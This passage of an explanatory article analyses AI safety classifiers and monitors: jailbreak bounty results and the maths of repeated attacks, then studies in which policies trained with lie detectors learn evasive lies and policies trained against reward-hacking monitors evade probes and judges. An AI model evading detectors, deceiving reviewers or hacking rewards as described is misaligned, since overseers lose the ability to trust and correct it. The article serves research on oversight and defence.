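| Production-grade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

For the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the two-stage system, they set the larger classifier's threshold to give the same 0.1% rate when it ran alone. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They could set it this low because a flag from the small classifier only triggers a check by the larger one.

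The last-generation system and the exchange classifier both had a 0.1% FPR on WildChat, but attackers found vulnerabilities in the last-generation system at about twice the rate, and it refused about twice as much real traffic. An operator could not have told from the FPR alone which was safer, because nobody in the harmless sample was trying to get past the filter. On the bell curves from earlier sections, two classifiers with a threshold of 2.33 both have an FPR of 1%. If the best disguise lowers the average harmful score to 2 on one and 1 on the other, the first catches 37% of attacks and the second 9%.

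The 2025 prototype refused nearly 900 times as much traffic as the production-grade system, but red-teamers still submitted nine reports that answered more than six of ten questions, or about 1.9 per 1,000 hours. They found one vulnerability in the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 0.6 per 1,000. The questions and rules differed, and Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores came more from exploiting the grading than from getting past the filter. Even so, the results show no clear benefit from the extra refusals.

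Disguising an attack can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had worked against the previous-generation system and measured how they affected the guarded model's ability. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore give much worse help than an unguarded model would. The researchers are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third with a smaller loss.

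### How firm the ranking is

The last figure in the table rests on a single finding, so the drop from 0.019 to 0.005 may not reflect a steady improvement. The 95% intervals below for each system's true rate assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate.

| System | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
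| Two-stage | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production-grade | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. If the first system and the last, production-grade system were equally hard to beat, the production-grade system, which received 22% of their combined queries, would have one or none of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. That is too high to rule out luck. There is stronger evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, as all three newer systems do. Those three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first system. If all four were equally hard to beat, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

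Even these calculations are too generous, because queries are not independent trials. Red-teamers sent the production-grade system about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably slight variations or sent by scripts. Many low-effort queries lower the vulnerability rate without making the filter any stronger. Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, handing out practice questions with their checklists, and paying more for universal attacks. The filters guarded different Claude models too, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

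Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No attack in the bounty did so against the two-stage system.

According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures how well a filter withstands the people who enter for the prize on offer, which here reached $35,000. A government weapons programme would have more in common with the expert red-teamers than with those entrants.

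### A hundred tries

A filter that misses one attack in a hundred sounds strong. But suppose it misses each attempt with probability m, whatever happened before. It stops all of n attempts with probability (1 − m)^n, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 1%, 100 tries give a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
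|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold is a poor solution to this. To keep the chance of any attack getting through at 1% over 100 tries, the filter would have to miss only one attack in 10,000. On the bell curves, the threshold would have to drop from 0.67 to −0.72, which would raise the FPR from 25% to 76%.

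Real attempts are not independent, though, which can raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. Some requests are harder to get past a filter than others. In the 2025 bounty, only four reports answered the most resistant question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Suppose that the filter catches every attempt on half of the questions and misses 2% of attempts on the other half. The average miss rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one question at random and tries it 100 times succeeds 43% of the time instead of 63%. In the extreme case, where one disguise in a hundred always works and the rest never do, someone who picks a disguise at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success.

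Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's first try has a 0.01% chance of success and each failure teaches them enough to add 0.01 percentage points, the hundredth try still has only a 1% chance. But the chance of at least one success in the hundred tries is 40%, compared with 1% without learning. The red-teamers in the 2025 bounty could learn more than most real attackers, because for most of the programme Anthropic told them which of their answers had passed the halfway mark and let them submit once more. Google's automated attacker, by contrast, did not seem to learn from its feedback.

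Successes are correlated too. A jailbreak may take weeks to find, but anyone can then copy it and reuse it in seconds. A universal jailbreak works on all eight questions, so the attacker needs to find only one. If each question instead needed its own run of 100 independent tries at a 1% miss rate, the attacker would have a 63% chance of success on each question and about a 2.5% chance (0.63^8) of getting all eight.

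Anthropic's newer classifiers have been tested against longer attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills, behind a wider set of classifiers. According to SC Media, an automated red-teamer that had 400 turns to complete an offensive hacking task, and could rewind whenever it was blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. If every turn had the same independent chance of success, these rates would mean about one success in 7,200 turns for Fable 5 and one in 480 for Opus 4.8. If each 400-turn run had an independent 5.4% chance of success, an attacker who repeated the run 20 times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the tasks were simple, and at launch Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

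Anthropic does not expect to stop every attempt. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's hacking safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

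### Bans, fees and patches

An account ban limits the number of tries. If the operator closes an account after k flags and the classifier misses a fraction m of attempts, an attacker who keeps going until the ban gets at least one attempt through with probability 1 − (1 − m)^k. At a miss rate of 1%, that is 1% if a single flag closes the account and about 5% if it takes five. The attacker can open another account, so the ban's effect depends on the price of a new one. If a new account takes $10 worth of money and trouble, each successful attempt costs an average of about $990 under the one-flag rule and $200 under the five-flag rule. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the figures are about $100,000 and $20,000. A ban therefore adds little unless the filter is already good, which fits the deterrence condition from arms inspections.

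As with Google's probes, the one-flag rule would also affect honest users. At the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag.

Charging for blocked requests is a gentler way to discourage repeated attempts. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic bills some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It does this only for the classifiers with the lowest false positive rates, such as the biology one, and doesn't charge for blocked hacking requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a false alarm on a 1,000-token prompt costs an honest user one cent. An attacker who sent 198,000 such prompts, as many as the red-teamers sent to the production-grade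 system, would pay about $2,000. That might deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group.

Patching limits how long a successful jailbreak stays useful. If attackers need S days to find one and the operator needs P days to notice and fix it, a working jailbreak exists for a share of the time equal to

P / (S + P)

If S is 30 days, the model is open 9% of the time when a fix takes three days and half the time when a fix takes 30 days. Short openings are little use to a project that needs weeks of help. But the formula assumes that attackers start from scratch after every patch, and they usually know more than they did the first time.

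Fable 5 is a real example. Three days after its launch, the US government restricted exports of the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and restored access on July 1. The patch took under three weeks, and no one could exploit the gap during that time because the model was unavailable. Anthropic also found that weaker models could produce everything the bypass had produced. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the patch used up some of the false-alarm budget, and further patches may do the same.

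The clock on a patch starts only when the operator notices the problem, and a filter cannot report the attacks it misses. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe one way to find them. After each response, a short extra instruction asks Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% FPR. (The stronger classifier makes mistakes of its own, so 78% is a rate of agreement more than a true TPR.)

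An FPR of 1% is 20 times the refusal rate of the production-grade filter. It is tolerable here because the assessment comes after the answer and includes a priority score for human reviewers, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. Repetition also starts to work against the attacker. If monitoring catches 78% of harmful conversations independently, someone who needs five of them has about a 0.05% chance (0.22^5) of escaping notice in all five. The true figure is higher, because a disguise that gets past the assessment once will often do so again. Still, Zhang and colleagues write that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

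### What happens after a flag

The earlier filters refused a flagged request or cut off the answer. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, the system usually passes it to a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. An honest user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so a false alarm is much less harmful. This reduces F, the penalty for a false alarm in the threshold formula, and therefore lowers the best threshold.

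The bell-curve example shows how much this can change. As in the first section, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a miss counts 8.3, and attackers have found a disguise that lowers their scores by 1. The last two columns give the total loss when a false alarm counts 1 (perhaps for a refusal) and when it counts 0.1 (perhaps for a switch to a weaker model).

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Loss with refusals | Loss with a weaker model |
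|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99 | 63 | 620 | 531 |
| 1.33 | 915 | 25 | 1,123 | 299 |

If the system refuses flagged requests, the operator should barely move the threshold, as before. If it sends them to the weaker model, lowering the threshold from 2.24 to the new optimum of 1.09 cuts the loss by more than 40%. At 1.09, the filter catches 82% of the disguised attacks and flags 14% of harmless requests. The two cases have the same ROC curve and differ only in how the system responds to a flag.

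This leaves out the help an attacker gets from the weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that on hacking tasks the guarded model performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 ends up answering. A caught attacker therefore still gets whatever help Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow. If that help were worth a fifth as much as Fable 5's, each catch would prevent a fifth less harm, and the best threshold would rise from 1.09 to 1.20. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the weaker model is much less dangerous than the stronger one.

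Anthropic set low thresholds for Fable 5, so the classifiers block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin serves the same purpose as the threshold shift in Hardt and colleagues' model of spam. A disguise that slightly lowers a request's score can get a probably harmless request from the band through, but a truly harmful one still scores above the threshold. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got only requests from this band past the classifiers.

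At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the production-grade filter refused, because a session contains many queries. If a session had 20 independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, five times the older rate. The new classifiers also have a much broader scope. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with ordinary questions, because the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months.

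In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The drop came partly from a better classifier and partly from a narrower definition of what to block. Changing the threshold alone could not have achieved it without letting through many more dangerous requests. Anthropic reports how much false alarms fell but gives no figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

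The next version, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a wider safety margin, because the model is a better hacker, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports that the company has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that hacking-related interventions fell by roughly 60% per session for some users. The same article quotes the founder of a model-routing company whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Switching to a weaker model evidently still inconveniences users, though how much varies a great deal between them. Someone who asks about a blood test may never notice the difference, whereas Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development even after the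 August update.

Telling users about each switch gives attackers feedback, so Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company soon decided that it had made the wrong trade-off and promised to make the switches visible. Developers using the model's API would also get a reason for each refusal, which helps honest developers rephrase their requests but also shows attackers which classifier to work on.

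## A lie detector in preference training: honesty or evasion

A language model in training can also adapt to a classifier. Developers train chatbots partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, a process called preference learning. If reviewers can't spot plausible lies, training rewards those lies. A lie detector could help the reviewers, but training might then reward whichever lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and found that training could produce either honesty or evasion of the detector, depending largely on the detector's threshold.

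### Labelling with a lie detector

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations, written by commercial language models. Each conversation includes background facts for an AI assistant, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, the assistant has been told that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant describes the incident in the truthful answer and denies that there was one in the deceptive answer.

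The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations and used 90% for preference learning. It separates lies from truth very well on the preference-learning conversations, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993.

They simulated two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth, because they don't recognise it. Expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject most of them, but they see only the answers that the detector flags. This gives three rewards:

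| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

A standard formula turns the rewards into choices between the two answers:

chance of preferring the lie = e^(reward for lie) / (e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth))

Reviewers therefore prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for flagged lies, but their rewards give 12%.)

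The detector has no other role in training, whereas some methods use a probe's score directly as a penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained with such a penalty quickly evade a probe that stays fixed. Cundy and Gleave's detector also reads the original model's activations, even when it scores the trained model's answers, so the trained model can evade it only by wording its answers differently.

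### When lying should stop paying

Suppose the detector's misses were random, so that every lie had the same chance of getting through. Then

expected reward for lying = 2 × (1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying no longer has the higher expected reward once the TPR reaches one third. Cundy and Gleave give the formula for the expected reward, but we calculated the break-even point ourselves. It matches the deterrence condition for arms inspections. Compared with telling the truth, a successful lie gains 1 and a detected lie loses 2, so b is 2 and the required TPR is 1/(1 + 2).

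By this standard, even a mediocre detector would be well worth the labelling and review effort. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. With only 300 labelled examples, they could train a detector that catches 80% of lies at a 5% FPR. Finding the training examples and reviewing all the flagged answers would take about 18,000 expert reviews. If the developer used those reviews to check randomly chosen answers instead, they would cover 15% of the lies, and the model would still benefit from lying. With the detector, the expected reward for lying falls to −0.4.

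### Two ways to train, and a penalty for drifting

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which gave them a starting model for two further methods.

The first, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), trains the policy on its own answers. It needs a reward model, a separate model trained on the reviewers' choices to predict how much they would like an answer. For each question, the policy writes eight answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The policy can therefore produce a kind of answer that appears nowhere in the dataset, and training will reinforce it if it scores well.

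Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy generates no answers of its own during training, so it gets no feedback on new ways of lying.

Both methods discourage the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. GRPO maximises

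reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without such a penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

We can calculate how strong the penalty has to be. If a missed lie earns 1 more in reward than the truth, the policy that maximises this expression multiplies the starting odds of a missed lie against the truth by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model tells missed lies in 5% of its answers and the truth in the other 95%.

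| β | Odds of lying multiplied by | Share of lies after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

Cundy and Gleave set the penalty weight β to 0.1 by default. At that strength, the penalty alone could not keep the policy honest if training worked perfectly and the reward model predicted exactly which lies the detector would miss.

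### What GRPO learned

When the detector's TPR was below roughly 70%, the GRPO policies lied in over 85% of their answers, compared with about 22% for the original model before any of this training. The change from honesty to lying was abrupt, though Cundy and Gleave place it at a TPR of about 60%, 70% or 75% in different passages. The next table shows three of their trained policies.

| Training method | Detector's TPR | Answers that were lies |
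|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A TPR of 57% is far above the break-even point of one third, so lying would have been a losing strategy if the detector had caught the policy's lies at that rate. But the TPR is an average over the dataset's lies, which other models wrote, and training shifts the policy towards lies that the detector misses.

Suppose that 80% of the lies in the dataset are blunt and the detector catches 85% of them, while the other 20% are evasive and it catches 10%. The overall TPR is then 70%. The average reward is −0.55 for a blunt lie and 1.7 for an evasive one, compared with 1 for the truth. A policy that tells only evasive lies therefore gets more reward than an honest one, and the detector's TPR against that policy is 10%.

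A higher TPR produced honest policies even though the best possible policy was still a deceptive one, since a missed lie still earned a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave's main explanation is that the reward model had too few examples to learn what the missed lies had in common. Out of 58,500 lies in the preference data, a detector with a 70% TPR misses about 17,600, one with a 90% TPR about 5,900 and one with a 99% TPR about 600.

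They tested this explanation with a stronger reward model, which learned from the rewards themselves instead of the reviewers' noisy choices. Policies trained with it became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. This result fits the explanation, but it also means a threshold that keeps one model honest may fail with a better learner. The explanation is probably incomplete. The stronger reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies at a TPR of 70% and about 35% at 88%. That drop seems too small to explain why lying fell from about 90% to about 25%.

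### A false-alarm cap of 0.1% or 1%

Cundy and Gleave usually set the threshold by choosing a false positive rate. A target of 0.1% gave a true positive rate of about 68%, and a target of 1% gave about 91%. They then varied the KL penalty at each setting.

At the 0.1% setting, when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. The share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. At the 1% setting, weakening the penalty had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty was partly responsible for honesty at the lower TPR, whereas at the higher one the policy stayed honest because the reward model hadn't learned from the few missed lies.

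A developer used to setting thresholds for chatbot filters might well choose 0.1%, since the FPR there is a measure of how many honest users the filter annoys. Here a false alarm merely sends a truthful answer to an expert, who approves it. Among 58,500 truthful answers, moving from 0.1% to 1% adds only about 530 false alarms. It also sends the experts about 13,500 more lies, on top of the 40,000 or so they already have to read. The stricter cap therefore saves about a quarter of the expert reviews, but almost entirely by letting lies through, and it risks a policy that lies most of the time. (If lies were rare, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the reviews.)

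The FPR matters more in a variant that rejects every flagged answer without expert review. This saves 48,600 reviews at a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, but truthful answers that the detector flags now earn −1, so false alarms distort the rewards. In early tests, this variant also produced mostly honest policies at TPRs of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where false alarms became common.

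### Three hundred examples are too few

The 0.1% setting was also less exact than it sounds. Cundy and Gleave chose each threshold using about 300 validation examples. One false alarm among 300 truthful answers is an FPR of 0.33%, so a target of 0.1% or 0.01% means only that the threshold produced no false alarms in the sample.

Such a threshold could have almost any low FPR. A sample of 300 would contain no false alarms 74% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, 22% of the time if it were 0.5%, and about 5% of the time if it were 1%. On the much larger preference dataset, an FPR of 0.1% corresponded to a TPR of about 50%, not 68%, so the threshold labelled 0.1% must have had a higher FPR in practice. Two developers who both aimed for an FPR of 0.1% could end up with quite different TPRs, in the range where GRPO policies switch between honesty and lying.

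More data would solve this, since 10,000 truthful answers would produce about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%. Setting the threshold by TPR takes less data, because 300 lies are enough to measure a TPR of 90% to within about three or four percentage points. But this is the TPR for lies in the dataset, and however many of those we collect, we can't use them to determine how many of the trained policy's own lies the detector will catch.

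### Why DPO stayed more honest

DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic TPRs, and the rate rose gradually as the TPR fell. At a TPR of 82%, a policy that only copied the reviewers' preferences would lie in about 23% of its answers, while the DPO policy in the table lied in 15%. Changing β made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with one fixed pair per question, DPO can't easily learn which features of a lie helped it evade detection.

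I am wary of treating DPO as the safe choice. It usually improves a model less than methods like GRPO, so some of the honesty of DPO-trained models may reflect weaker optimisation. This also gives a developer who wants the most capable model a reason to avoid DPO. The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, so a rate just under 25% is no improvement. The most honest policy in the table came from GRPO with a sensitive detector.

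Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, provide some separate evidence that a probe remains usable after DPO. They used a probe to select the preferred answer in each pair. DPO on those pairs cut toxic answers from 23% to 14%, and the probe still separated toxic from harmless answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.977. They used a model with only one billion parameters and ran each experiment once.

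### Catching the evasive answers later

The deceptive GRPO policies' lies did not look completely honest to the detector. Almost all answers from the policy trained at a TPR of 57% scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. In one conversation, a visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental record. The truthful answer in the dataset scored about 0.00000002, while two false answers from a GRPO policy scored 0.0006 and 0.12.

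A developer could therefore catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. Training did not reward the policy for scoring further below the threshold, so the policy resembles the attacker in the first section who used just enough disguise to pass. Lowering the threshold probably works best as a check on a finished model, because the scores could fall again if the developer retrained the policy using the lower threshold. The false alarms would be harder to accept for the DPO policy, because 85% of its answers were true.

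With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the lies were also easy for people to spot, because every answer followed the same cautious template. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a developer can't count on a repeated template to reveal lying.

### Advice, limits and a replication

Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90% on the kind of data the developer will use, training methods like DPO that don't explore, and a strong KL penalty towards an honest starting model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling process, to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used for labelling.

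Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for the most advanced models, because developers now use very weak ones when training models to reason. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), the common form of the penalty helps a model stay factual but limits its gains in reasoning. Cundy and Gleave also used only one dataset, in which every lie contradicts something in the conversation, and they replaced human reviewers with a fixed formula. Their detector's training data came from the same source as the data it labelled.

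Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the GRPO experiments with a closely related method and models of up to 405 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave are co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. A high TPR again led to mostly honest policies, but the rate of lying changed more gradually with the TPR than in the original experiments.

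At a TPR of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if its score was below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. The larger models' reward models were better at learning the cheap reviewers' preference for lies, but they found that the larger models' greater honesty before reinforcement learning offset this. The cheaper variant without expert reviews did about as well as the full method, even with an FPR of around 50%, so the earlier rise in lying above a TPR of 90% did not recur.

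The original experiment may have undercounted evasive lies. Both studies used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer was deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions. For one policy trained at a TPR of 70%, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of answers as lies under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. The verdicts differed on 33 answers. A person who checked those answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the one from the stricter instructions on 28.

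False alarms became a serious problem when the detector's training data came from a different source. The next table gives the FPR that Hollinsworth and colleagues reported at a TPR of 90%.

| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

At an FPR of 67%, experts would have to read two thirds of all truthful answers, and the detector would save them little work.

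A detector with a high overall TPR can also miss nearly all lies of one kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected examples of deception in the models' own words, usually by instructing the models to deceive, but about 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's lies came without instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of that model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. If it caught 99% of the instructed lies, its overall TPR for the smaller model would still be about 91%, enough to meet Cundy and Gleave's recommendation.

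Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the spontaneous lies are subtle and that several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does, so they don't conclude that the detector is broken. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that detectors tested on lies a model tells on request may not work on lies it has learned through training. Under the original rewards, a lie that the detector catches 9% of the time earns 1.73 on average, compared with 1 for the truth.

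## Monitors for reward hacking: penalties, thresholds and screening

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector only selected which answers expert reviewers would read. A developer can also connect a monitor directly to the reward, usually to counter reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) test several ways of using a monitor against reward hacking and recommend a far lower threshold in training than most operators would accept in a product.

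### Three tasks with loopholes

In the first task, the model solves programming problems. It earns 3 for code that passes every test and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can also replace the test function with its own so that wrong code passes. In the second, it answers patients' medical questions. Each question ends with a suggested diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, as it might from a reviewer who likes agreeable answers. In the third, it writes a short biography. The reward adds up scores for accuracy, detail and quality but counts detail double, so the model can earn more by inventing facts.

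Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. Each training step compared 16 answers to each of 16 problems. They ran each setting ten times, shuffling the problems each time. A programming run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if correct solutions almost disappeared. With no monitor, all ten programming runs ended in hacking.

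They then added one of two monitors. The first was a probe with the same design as one of Google's, trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming. The second was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, which scored each answer from 0 to 10 using a general description of reward hacking. They set both thresholds for a target FPR of 5%, on its own deception data for the probe and on programming answers for the judge. Each flag subtracted 3 from the reward, so a detected hack earned 0.5 instead of 3.5, but most runs still ended in hacking.

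A policy can evade a probe in two ways. It can write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Its activations can also change so that the same text gets a lower score, which they call representation evasion. They told the two apart by feeding the trained model's answers back through the original model and comparing the probe's scores. Semantic evasion came first, and the activations shifted only after hacking had become common. Cundy and Gleave's set-up allowed only semantic evasion.

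The judge was vulnerable to answers that included explanations. The share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge. No single feature of this sort correlated more than weakly with the judge's mistakes, so the policy probably evaded the judge through many small changes at once.

### Random errors and correlated errors

To find out how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that make mistakes purely at random. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy takes the true label of each answer and reverses it 10% of the time. By the time hacking usually took off, about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem, which gives

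expected reward for hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

expected reward for trying = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying is therefore better on average. (The second line subtracts the penalty from 10% of all honest attempts. Wong and colleagues mention only correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45.)

Rearranging the two lines gives a general condition. When the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, hacking stops paying once

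TPR − FPR ≥ 1 − share of honest attempts that succeed

This rule adds false alarms to the break-even rule for lying. At a 35% success rate, the monitor's detection rate must exceed its false-alarm rate by 65 percentage points. The next table compares the simulated monitors with the real ones, whose rates Wong and colleagues measured on labelled programming answers.

| Monitor | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Gap |
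|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 64 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |

On these figures, the judge should have come close to removing the incentive to hack and done much better than the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. But the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the model's programming. The 70% monitor's accuracy doesn't explain this, because at that accuracy a hack still earns 1.4 on average, compared with 0.65 for an honest attempt.

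This happens because the real monitors' errors are correlated with some feature of the answer, such as a style of explanation, so a policy that produces more of that feature gets more mistakes in its favour. Suppose a monitor catches every hack except those in one disguise, which makes up a tenth of hacks at first. The average hack earns 0.8, as it does with random errors. But a disguised hack earns 3.5, so training makes it more common, as with the evasive lies in the last section, and the TPR falls from 90% towards zero. If the errors were random, the monitor would still catch 90% of hacks however the policy wrote them.

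Labelled data collected before training can't show how exploitable a monitor's errors are. Another judge, GLM 5.1, had almost the same TPR and FPR as Qwen3 235B on the labelled answers, but the policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues tested only four. Reasoning before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

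Training a probe on the hack itself also helped. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then restarted training with that probe as the monitor. When they repeated the same three runs, no hacking broke through and the activations did not shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as with the original probe. Few developers could afford to do every large training run twice, so the seven new runs better indicate how the method would work in practice.

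### What a lower threshold does in training

Wong and colleagues set three thresholds for the original probe, targeting FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% on the deception data. The next table shows how those thresholds performed on programming answers. We calculated the last two columns with the earlier formula, again assuming that 35% of honest attempts succeed.

| Target FPR | Actual FPR | TPR | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
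|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The threshold set for a 10% false positive rate flagged four in ten harmless answers, because programming answers don't resemble the data used to set it. False alarms matter less in training than in a chatbot filter, because each one spoils only one of the 256 answers in a step, while a missed hack trains the policy to hack. Wong and colleagues therefore advise developers to accept a high false positive rate to get a high true positive rate.

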